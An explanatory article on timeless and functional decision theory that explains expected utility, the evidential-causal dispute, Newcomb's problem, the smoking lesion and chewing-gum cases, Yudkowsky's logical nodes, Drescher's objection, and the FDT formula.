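# Timeless and Functional Decision Theory

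## Two rival rules of choice and the problems that divide them

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are closely related theories of rational choice. An agent who follows either one treats her choice as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere, for instance in a copy of her or in the mind of someone predicting what she will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised TDT and later developed FDT with his colleague Nate Soares. Both theories respond to a dispute among philosophers, ongoing since the 1970s, between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). EDT and CDT recommend the same act in almost every ordinary decision, but they recommend different acts in a handful of artificial problems, and TDT and FDT start from those problems.

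### Expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. Its usual starting point is expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility (a number for how much she wants it) by its probability and adds up the products. She then picks the option with the highest total.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

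The student could also talk herself out of studying. Whether she passes or fails, she will have had more fun if she didn't study, so she may as well not study. This is an argument from dominance, where one option dominates another if it is better whatever state the world is in. The argument fails here because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Both sides of the dispute accept this, but they disagree about what "depends" should mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a coin of unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss because the first is evidence about the bias, but the first heads doesn't cause the second. A theorist has to decide whether the probabilities used to calculate expected utility should track evidence or causal influence.

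Evidential decision theorists choose evidence. Their agent weighs each outcome *o* by its probability given the act *a*, which is the ordinary conditional probability, P(*o* and *a*) divided by P(*a*):

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

In effect she looks for the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. Causal decision theorists want the probability that the outcome would have if she made the act happen, with everything the act does not cause left as it was:

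EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and is only one way to make the causal rule exact. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that an agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would happen". In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1976) developed this suggestion and separated an act's value as news from its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. Lewis and Brian Skyrms instead wrote causal facts into the description of the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions give equivalent advice in any case that meets their background assumptions. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use Pearl's version, which they consider among the easiest to formalize.

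### Conditioning on a variable and setting it

Pearl's method needs a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show what influences what. For example, a graph might have three nodes for the air pressure, the reading on a barometer, and whether a storm comes.

Barometer ← Pressure → Storm

Air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, but neither the barometer nor the storm directly affects the other. Suppose pressure is low on half of all days, the barometer reads correctly 90% of the time, and a storm follows low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.2.

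Someone who sees a low reading on the barometer should conclude, by conditioning on it, that the pressure is low with probability 0.9. Her probability of a storm becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Now suppose that she intervenes instead, opening the case and pushing the needle to "low" with her finger. The pressure no longer determines where the needle points, so she cuts the arrow from pressure to barometer. The probability of low pressure stays at 0.5, and the probability of a storm is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. In general, computing the effect of an intervention means fixing the variable, cutting the arrows into it, recomputing whatever lies downstream, and leaving everything else unchanged.

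Causal decision theory treats an agent's act as an intervention on the world, while evidential decision theory treats it as evidence about the world. The two rules assign an act the same expected utility when it is correlated with the outcome only because it causes the outcome, as studying is with passing the exam. They differ only when the act is evidence of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

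The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted both. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

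| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If dollars stand for utility, the evidential sum for one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (The $999,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares print at this step is a slip.) For two-boxing it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box, unless she is already certain that she will take two, in which case the conditional probability for one-boxing is undefined. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential sum whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

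Let *p* be the probability that box B is full. The causal agent reasons that her choice cannot change the past, so *p* is the same whether she takes one box or two. One-boxing is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. This is the student's dominance argument again, but the causal theorist holds that it is sound here because the contents of the box do not causally depend on the act. A predictor who can follow this reasoning leaves box B empty, so the causal agent typically gets $1,000.

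One-boxers point to that result: nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and the agent is free to do the same. Two-boxers have a comparably strong argument, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether box B is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice without seeing the signal, and it seems odd to act against the known advice of a well-wisher who has all the facts. Two-boxers also reply that people in business class are richer on average than people in economy, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. On this view, a one-boxer who won $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Philosophers remain divided, with 39.0% favouring two boxes and 31.2% favouring one in a 2020 survey of the profession.

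### The smoking lesion

The evidential agent at least ends up with the money in Newcomb's problem, but her reasoning seems only to make her worse off in the smoking lesion, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Skyrms. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion in the arteries makes the people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Of the people without it, 1% get the cancer. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion and can do nothing about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

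The causal agent smokes, because her chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking is worth $1,000 to her. The evidential agent considers what smoking would indicate about whether she has the lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's simple model, the smokers are exactly the people with the lesion, so her chance of escaping cancer is 1% if she smokes and 99% if she refrains. The expected value of smoking is therefore $11,000 and that of refraining is $990,000, so she refrains, even though she knows that refraining does not lower her risk of cancer.

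A looser correlation produces the same split. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets the probability of cancer at 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for others, with utilities of 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for not smoking and staying healthy, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for cancer without smoking. The evidential expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking, but in causal terms smoking is better by 1 with or without cancer. According to the textbook, tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted a similar story, in which a gene caused both the craving and the disease, because they expected people who believed it to keep smoking. By the evidential calculation, those people should have quit, just as they should if cigarettes caused cancer.

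Some evidential theorists reply that the lesion has to work through a craving. An agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds none, so she may smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the felt urge, and associate it with Ellery Eells. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent following the resulting version of EDT smokes in this problem but also takes both boxes in Newcomb's, and so gives up the million that made EDT attractive to one-boxers.

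### One structure, two intuitions

The tickle defence moves EDT from one pair of answers to the other because the two problems look like the same problem. Each part of the first has a counterpart in the second:

| Part of the story | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact that the act cannot change | The agent's predisposition | The lesion |
| What follows from the hidden fact | The prediction, and so box B full or empty | Cancer or health |
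| Large stake | $1,000,000 in box B | $1,000,000 for not dying of cancer |
| Small sure gain | $1,000 in box A | $1,000 from smoking |
| Act that secures the small gain | Taking both boxes | Smoking |

Yudkowsky and Soares show that the same probability model fits both problems with its variables renamed, and they credit this insight to Gibbard and Harper. By their account, Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent cannot consistently one-box and smoke. If she lets the correlation with the hidden fact guide her, she one-boxes and refrains from smoking. If she ignores it, she takes both boxes and smokes.

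But someone who faces both problems repeatedly will collect about a million dollars nearly every time she one-boxes. If she smokes, she will be $1,000 better off and no more likely to fall ill. One-boxing and smoking looks like the best combination, but neither the causal nor the evidential rule in its standard form leads to both choices.

The usual response is to give up one of the two intuitions. On this view, refraining from smoking is clearly irrational, one-boxing is equivalent to it, and Newcomb's predictor simply pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's earlier work on TDT. A causal agent is offered two precommitments, binding steps that fix a later choice. One commits her to taking a single box, before the predictor makes her forecast, and the other commits her to not smoking, before the cancer spreads. She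 will want the first, because she can expect $990,000 with it and only $11,000 without it, as a predictable two-boxer. She will turn down the second, because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without improving her health. The two problems therefore differ even by her own causal reasoning, because the predictor studies her and responds to what she is going to do, while her choices have no effect on the lesion.

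The causal theorist can grant all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she may accept that it is rational to become a one-boxer beforehand and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act once they are in place. For her, the asymmetry matters only while she can still influence the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think it also matters at the moment of choice. FDT is their attempt to get both answers from one rule, which has the agent imagine that the prediction would vary with her choice but the cancer would not.

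### Why AI researchers took up the question

A predictor with 99% accuracy is close to science fiction when it predicts human beings, but something similar is ordinary for computer programs. Anyone can copy a program, and two copies given the same input will produce the same output unless something random enters. Anyone with the source code can also run it in advance to find out what it will do. Wei Dai, one of the first to write on these theories, asked readers of *Towards a New Decision Theory* to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and to consider how it should choose an output. For such an agent, working out what else depends on its choice is an engineering problem. MIRI's researchers expected AI systems to become capable enough for a bad decision to be catastrophic, and they wanted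 decision procedures that people could rely on.

Dai published that post in August 2009, when he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon write up the timeless theory he had been hinting at. It was an early step towards updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the plan that is best according to her initial beliefs and does not revise it after making observations. Yudkowsky answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a quick list of starting ideas, and published the full report, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), a year later. In it he extended causal graphs to cover uncertainty about what computations will output, and claimed that his theory gives the one-box answer in Newcomb's problem and the causal answer in Solomon's problem, a relative of the smoking lesion. In 2015 Soares and his colleague Fallenstein discussed two ideas that later work draws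 on: choosing a whole policy, meaning an action for every observation the agent might make, and reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different.

The name "functional decision theory" came with two papers, and the one begun later appeared first. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes that paper as the older draft; material cut from it became a shorter introduction, which circulated before the longer paper was ready. The shorter paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020. In it, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present new counterexamples to both standard theories, including a case in which they hold that another act causally dominates the best one.

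## Timeless decision theory and its causal graphs

When an agent using causal decision theory cuts the arrows into her act, the prediction in Newcomb's problem stays the same whichever act she considers. In his 2010 paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky keeps Pearl's method of setting variables but argues that the usual graph leaves out something the agent knows. He adds nodes for the results of calculations that nobody has yet worked out and treats the agent's own decision as one of those results.

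### Two calculators

Causal graphs rely on the Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. For example, someone on Earth rolls a die, writes the number on two slips, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, somebody rolls another die and adds the two numbers. The totals correlate because both include the roll from Earth. But anyone who already knows that roll learns nothing more about the Mongolian total by hearing the Neptune one, so the roll is said to "screen off" one total from the other.

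Yudkowsky then replaces the dice with two calculators, one in each place, that will multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. An observer has inspected them transistor by transistor but has not done the multiplication. A trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of 50%. She has accounted for every physical cause, including the factory that made both machines, and the calculators are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. The two displays should therefore be independent under the Markov condition, with a 50% chance of showing different numbers, but she is sure that they will match.

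Her bets would show that she does not treat the two displays as independent. She might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolian display reads 669,186, or $1 for a similar ticket that pays if the display on Neptune reads 669,168. But she would not pay even ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both happen, although that ticket would be worth $25 if the displays were independent.

The repair is a logical node, which stands for the output of the calculation itself:

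Mongolian calculator → Mongolian display ← Output of 678 × 987 → Neptune display ← Neptune calculator

An observer can learn this node's value only indirectly, from a display, a pocket calculator or a calculation on paper, and can then infer what every other working device will show.

Yudkowsky argues that it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible values of 678 × 987, even though the product is fixed. Someone who has to bet on the answer before working it out needs a number to put into the expected utility formula, whether or not she calls it a probability. He claims only that uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, and denies that the product exists somewhere and acts on the displays. He leaves open how to assign the probabilities, and suggests for now that one "ask a human mathematician".

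The argument works only for a fully specified computation, an algorithm together with its inputs. The algorithm "multiply by 987" gives different outputs for different inputs, but 678 × 987 has the same output wherever anyone computes it.

### A decision as an output

The second addition applies this to a person. Suppose Andy's mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies him and his surroundings and runs the copy. The copy hears the same recording that the original will hear, which announces that box B is already either full or empty. The predictor fills box B if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. His choice comes too late to have any causal effect on what is in the box, but he and the copy are like the two calculators.

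Andy's act at 8 a.m. ← Output of Andy's decision computation → Copy's act → Box B

An outside observer needs the middle node even if she knows everything about Andy's state at 7 a.m., because she may still not know what he will decide, and she expects the two acts to agree.

Yudkowsky contrasts this graph with the reasoning of Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand games. When Bob sees a player take one box, he confidently predicts that she will find a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he cuts his act off from its causes and treats the box's contents as independent of his choice. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has abandoned a graph that worked a thousand times only because he is now the player. Worse, Bob imagines a world in which the same computation returns "both boxes" in the copy and "one box" in him, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 has one value in Mongolia and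 another on Neptune.

A timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds. Her computation has only one output, so every option she considers but does not take describes something that could not have happened. Yudkowsky grants this. His defense is that while she is deliberating, she cannot tell which of the worlds she imagines are impossible, whereas Bob can see the contradiction in his.

Bob's graph can also lead him into a bad bet. Suppose the predictor has filled box B on 63 of 100 past occasions, and Bob takes 63% as his probability that it is full. A third button lets him take both boxes and stake $100 on a side bet that pays $500 if box B is full. He calculates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses the button. The predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left box B empty, so he leaves with $900. Bob can avoid this if he knows that he will two-box, but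 that requires knowing his decision before he makes it.

The causal theorist can reply that if some force the predictor did not foresee pushed the "only box B" button for Bob, he would get nothing, just as his graph implies. Yudkowsky accepts that no experiment can settle the dispute, because each theory predicts the result of the act chosen and they disagree about the results of the acts not chosen. He also notes that anyone can use the new graphs to assign probabilities without adopting the new rule of choice. The calculator example strongly supports using logical nodes in forecasting, but the claim that an agent should choose by setting one needs a separate argument.

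### The decision procedure

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky stated that claim as a rule: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The rule covers every instance of the computation, including other people's simulations of it. An agent who follows the rule takes five steps.

1. She builds a causal graph of her situation, with logical nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. One of these nodes, *C*, stands for the output of the computation with which she is now deciding.
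2. She conditions on what she knows of that computation's starting state, such as her beliefs and desires.
3. For each act *a* open to her, she sets *C* to *a* and recomputes whatever lies downstream, including the acts of copies and the forecasts of predictors.
4. She calculates the expected utility of each resulting picture of the world.
5. She outputs the act with the highest total.

In symbols, she picks the act *a* that maximizes

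Σ U(*o*) × P(*C* yields *a* □→ *o* | rest of the universe)

where the sum runs over outcomes *o*. The arrow □→ stands for "if it were that …, it would be that …", which she evaluates by setting the node in the graph. Compared with the causal formula, the only change is in what she sets: the output of a computation takes the place of a physical act.

The second step screens off whatever made the agent who she is, such as her genes or upbringing, so her choice gives her no further information about them. In the third step, she must set the node's value rather than draw ordinary inferences from it. Otherwise, an agent who knows that she always picks the best act could suppose that she crosses a road and infer that crossing must be safe. Setting the node also avoids a regress, because she can assume an output for her computation without first running it.

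In Andy's case, setting *C* to "one box" puts $1,000,000 in box B, and setting it to "both" leaves him with $1,000. When the predictor is fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. With a 99% accurate predictor, a timeless agent calculates the same expected payoffs for taking one box and two boxes as an evidential theorist does. The arrow points towards the prediction because changing Andy's computation would change the predictor's forecast, but changing the forecast would not change Andy. Yudkowsky calls this device "somewhat ad-hoc" and says one would have to discard it if it led an agent to imagine a world she could know to be inconsistent.

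The 2010 paper gives only the core of the procedure, in words. Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which requires an agent to still favour an act when she supposes that she has decided on it.

### Chewing gum

Newcomb's problem does not separate TDT from evidential theory, since both lead to one box. Solomon's problem does. Yudkowsky retells it with chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers may let that fact colour their judgment. A first study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who don't. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks the deaths down:

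| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Carries CGTA | 89% die | 99% die |
| Does not carry CGTA | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum protects everyone, because chewing it produces saliva that kills the bacteria. Chewers die more often because the gene makes people both vulnerable to abscesses and inclined to chew. (The two studies do not quite agree. Even if every carrier chewed and nobody else did, the death rates would be 89% and 11%.)

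Using those last figures, an evidential agent who does not know whether she has the gene compares an 89% risk if she chews gum with an 11% risk if she doesn't, so she avoids gum. If an agent instead holds her probability of carrying the gene fixed at one half, her risk is 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% if she chews and 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55% if she doesn't. Chewing also lowers the risk at any other fixed probability, by between 3 and 10 percentage points.

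But a timeless agent lets the contents of box B vary with her decision, so she needs a reason to hold the gene fixed. Yudkowsky finds one by asking how the correlation could have arisen. If everyone reasoned causally, everyone would start chewing as soon as the second study came out, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore imagines a population in which people without the gene decide by computation *E*, which follows the evidential rule and returns "avoid gum". The gene makes its carriers decide by computation *X*, which returns "chew".

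In the graph, the gene affects a person's health and also determines which computation her brain runs. It has no effect on what *X* returns, just as the factory that built the calculators has no effect on the product of 678 and 987. No arrow runs from the output of *X* to the gene either. If a carrier sets *X* to "avoid gum", all the carriers avoid gum but still have the gene, and 99% of them die instead of 89%. Avoiding gum also stops being a sign of good health, because everyone avoids it. The predictor, by contrast, fills the box by working out what the agent's computation returns, so the prediction is downstream of the logical node.

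On this analysis, the evidential agent makes another form of Bob's mistake. A carrier who thinks "if I had avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" imagines *X* returning one answer in her and a different answer in all other carriers.

Yudkowsky offers the graph as one possible mechanism. The gene might instead work, for example, by giving its carriers a craving. The second step of the procedure would then handle the case much as the tickle defence does, because the agent conditions on her craving. But the timeless agent can reason this way and still take one box in Newcomb's problem, because she can know her starting state without yet knowing what her computation will return, and the prediction depends on that output.

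### Precommitment and decision-determined problems

When Nozick published Newcomb's problem, he challenged one-boxers to explain how it differs from cases like the chewing gum problem, where they accept the dominance argument. Yudkowsky answers with a precommitment test, which he and Soares later applied to the smoking problem. An agent who follows causal decision theory would commit in advance to taking one box, but not to avoiding gum.

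He connects the test to a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which Row moves first and Column responds. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gets 1 more from U than from No-U, whatever Row does. Row can foresee this, so she plays D to get 2 instead of 1, and Column also gets 2. If Column could commit beforehand to No-U, Row would play No-D and Column would get 3. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky calls the need for such precommitments an expensive retreat to second-best. An agent who needs them would rewrite her decision rule if she could, so she lacks what he calls reflective consistency.

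He claims that TDT has this consistency, and that a causal or evidential agent able to modify herself would choose to imitate a timeless one. The claim is limited to problems that the 2010 paper calls decision-determined, in which the agent's algorithm affects the payoff only through the kind of decision it produces. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor rewards evidential and timeless one-boxers alike. A problem in which the predictor paid only agents with a particular line in their source code would not qualify, and no decision rule could guarantee a good payoff in it.

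A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* soon described a case where the restriction mattered, a tournament of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here mutual cooperation pays each player 5, mutual defection pays each player 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. An agent must submit a program to play against TDT programs that have access to her submission. Each TDT program is equally likely to face her program or another TDT program.

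If she submits a causal program, it will defect. A TDT program's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 if it cooperates, since other TDT programs will do the same, and 1 if it defects. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the causal program gets 6. If she submits a TDT program, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. So even a timeless agent would submit the causal program. If she had to play in person, she would want to turn herself into another kind of agent first.

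Yudkowsky replied that the case lies outside the class. The opponents respond to how the submitted program's decision depends on theirs, so two algorithms face different payoffs for the same move. This reply preserves the claim but excludes many games between programs that can read each other's code. He listed such games among his open problems.

### Drescher and the digit of pi

A more damaging objection concerned the graphs themselves. Yudkowsky had said that one computation, *D*, depends on another, *C*, if supposing an output for *C* lets one infer something new about the output of *D*. Gary Drescher (2010), in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, showed that this definition gives the agent control over too much.

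His case is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor uses an infallible simulation to find out whether the agent will take only one box if she sees the million. The predictor also picks a very remote digit of pi and computes whether it is zero. The agent can only give this a probability of 0.1. The predictor puts the million in the box if either the agent would one-box on seeing it or the digit is zero, but not both.

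Suppose she sees the million. If she takes one box, the simulation must have shown one-boxing, so the digit is not zero. If she takes both, the digit must be zero. She can infer the digit from her choice, so by Yudkowsky's definition the digit depends on her choice. If she wanted the digit to be zero badly enough, then under TDT she would take both boxes to make it zero. Yet over many trials, the digit is zero a tenth of the time among both one-boxers and two-boxers. Her way of choosing affects only how often she finds the million. She finds it 90% of the time if she would one-box and 10% of the time if she would not.

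Yudkowsky acknowledged that this part of the theory was unfinished and saw two ways forward. One was to work out which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true, and to draw arrows accordingly. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical knowledge gained by reasoning differently from knowledge gained by looking at the world. The agent learns of the link between her choice and the digit by looking at a box, so the graph should have the box downstream of both:

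Agent's computation → Simulation → Box ← Digit of pi

Setting the computation then changes the box and leaves the digit alone.

Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold. Someone who reads a theorem on an automatic theorem prover's screen learns mathematics by looking. Conversely, the predictor could derive from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the million is present, then tell the agent this as a mathematical result while her eyes are closed.

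Later in the thread Yudkowsky tried a more specific rule, in which the result of a computation is treated as a physical event once the computation has finished running somewhere, and anything learned from that event descends from it. He admitted that this looked a bit ad hoc, but it also handled a second case. Suppose a reliable informant has simulated the agent and some Agent X, and tells the agent that both make the same move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and cooperating would not change what is written there. Under the new rule, the informant's report descends from both moves and gives the agent no control over X. If the agent had instead compared her own program with another and proved, before either had run, that their outputs must match, she could treat the other program's move as depending on hers.

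Drescher still wanted to know what "depends" meant, because the arrows could not define it when drawing them required already knowing what depends on what. He also asked why the theory needed a causal graph at all, since an agent who could work out what would follow if a mathematical fact were different could ask directly whether one-boxing leads to the million. Dai answered that an early version of his updateless theory did essentially that.

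Yudkowsky had conceded much of this from the start. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he listed what he could not yet put in a graph, including computations that depend on other computations, correlate with them uncertainly, or reason about them without simulating them. In the 2010 paper he added that causal graphs are poorly suited to representing uncertainty about mathematical proofs, and that separating decision theory from causal graphs was too large a project for that paper. He argued in defence that causal theorists do no better, because they take the probabilities of their counterfactuals as given, and that what influences what is usually clear from the description of a philosophical problem. Drescher's case is a problem for this defence because Yudkowsky knew which graph he wanted, with the box downstream of the digit and the simulation, but had no principled rule that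 would produce it.

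## The decision rule of functional decision theory

Drescher had asked what it means for something to depend on an agent's decision, which the agent must know before she can draw her graph. In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares leave that question open and make the graph an input to the theory. Given a graph, the rule of functional decision theory (FDT) can be written in one line and differs from the causal rule in only two places.

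### Three rules in one notation

Evidential, causal and functional theorists all want the agent to maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares write the part they share as

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability of *o* in the hypothetical for *a*, the picture of the world that the agent builds to judge what would happen if she chose *a* after observing *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. The agent makes them out of her beliefs, but she need not believe what they depict. The theorists disagree only about how she should make them:

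EDT(P, *x*) = argmax E(V | Obs = *x*, Act = *a*)

CDT(P, G, *x*) = argmax E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT(P, G, *x*) = argmax E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | One of the acts open to the agent |
| *x* | What she has observed |
| P | Her probabilities for everything in her model |
| G | Her graph of what influences what |
| Act, Obs | The variables for what she does and what she observes |
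| V | The utility of the outcome |
| E(V \| …) | The average of V, weighted by probability, under the condition after the bar |
| do(…) | Pearl's intervention: set a variable and recompute only what lies downstream |
| argmax | The act *a* that makes the expression after it largest |

An evidential agent needs only the probability distribution P. She conditions on each act as she would on any other evidence, and leaves out acts to which she assigns probability zero. A causal agent also needs the graph G, which in her case contains only causal arrows. A functional agent's graph also contains logical nodes, like those in TDT, and her P assigns probabilities to their possible values.

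Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the evidential and causal rules in nearly the same way. But he complains that decision theorists, including Levinstein and Soares, call the agent's probabilities subjective without explaining how they relate to the facts. Yudkowsky and Soares at least stipulate the relation, since they use P and G to describe the agent's model of her situation and consider only agents whose models are accurate.

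### What changes from the causal rule

A functional agent, like a timeless one, sets an output, here FDT(P, G, *x*), whereas a causal agent sets her physical act. Levinstein and Soares summarize the rule as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action", using "algorithm" for what the 2017 paper calls a "function".

The rules also differ in how the agent uses an observation. A causal agent conditions on what she sees and sets the same variable, Act, whether she sees *x* or *y*. A functional agent doesn't condition on what she sees. She uses it to pick the variable she sets, which is FDT(P, G, *x*) if she sees *x* and FDT(P, G, *y*) if she sees *y*.

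In everyday cases she acts on her evidence just as a causal agent does, although the rule sounds as if she ignores it. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Half of all mornings are cloudy, and it rains on 60% of the cloudy ones. A dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, a wet walk without one is worth 0, and any walk with an umbrella is worth 8. A causal agent who sees clouds compares 8 for taking the umbrella with an expected 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it.

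A functional agent who sees clouds asks what her function should return for the input "clouds". In her hypotheticals, half of all mornings are still clear, and her choice makes no difference on those. If clear mornings contribute *k* to the total, she compares 0.5 × 8 + *k* with 0.5 × 4 + *k*. The gap shrinks from 4 to 2, but she takes the umbrella too. The change can matter only if the function's output for "clouds" also affects something else, such as how likely she is to see clouds in the first place. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she chooses a whole policy at once, but they set it aside because it matters only in certain problems with several agents.)

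### The agent's function in her own model

FDT appears on both sides of the equation that defines it. To compute FDT(P, G, *x*), the agent sets a variable in the model P called "FDT(P, G, *x*)", so the variable's name refers to the model that contains it. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the letters inside the brackets to mark the variable's name. Without underlining, the expression refers to the act the agent chooses.

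The agent needs only a name for her answer to begin calculating it because, like a timeless agent, she can suppose an output without first computing it. This addresses one reason to suspect a vicious circle, which is that she seems to need the answer before she can calculate it.

The other worry is size, since a model that contains a full description of itself would seem to need another description inside that one, and so on without end. The logician Stephen Kleene dealt with this in 1938. His second recursion theorem implies that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as an input, there is a program that behaves as the procedure would if someone fed it that program's own text. The trick, known as quining, also works in English:

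Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints all of it, even though it quotes only its first half. An agent's model can refer to itself in the same way, by containing a short recipe for reconstructing itself instead of a complete copy.

Kleene's theorem therefore shows that the variable can exist, but not which arrows should lead out of it or how the agent should choose consistent starting probabilities for her own future acts. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this last problem is not trivial even for an evidential agent.

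### Supposing a mathematical fact

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to do without a graph. They imagine an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical statement and updates P to represent a world where that statement holds. An agent could then choose the act *a* that maximizes

E(V | true(FDT(P, *x*) = *a*))

With such an operator, she could also ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, were false. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define the operator. Ordinary conditional probability won't work. If her function returns "one box", it does so by mathematical necessity, so an ideally coherent agent assigns probability zero to its returning "both", and conditioning on "both" would mean dividing by zero. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill states FDT's rule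 using P(S † A), the probability of S if the agent's algorithm were to output A. He mentions an objection that no probability function could work this way, because every probability function assigns probability 1 to all logical facts and whatever follows from them.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by requiring the graph as an input. If G already shows what changes when a given function's output changes, the agent can use Pearl's operator unchanged. They defend this by analogy with causal theory, in which the agent also needs a graph before she can calculate anything. The analogy holds for the formula, but Pearl has explained how people can learn causal arrows from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for logical arrows. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

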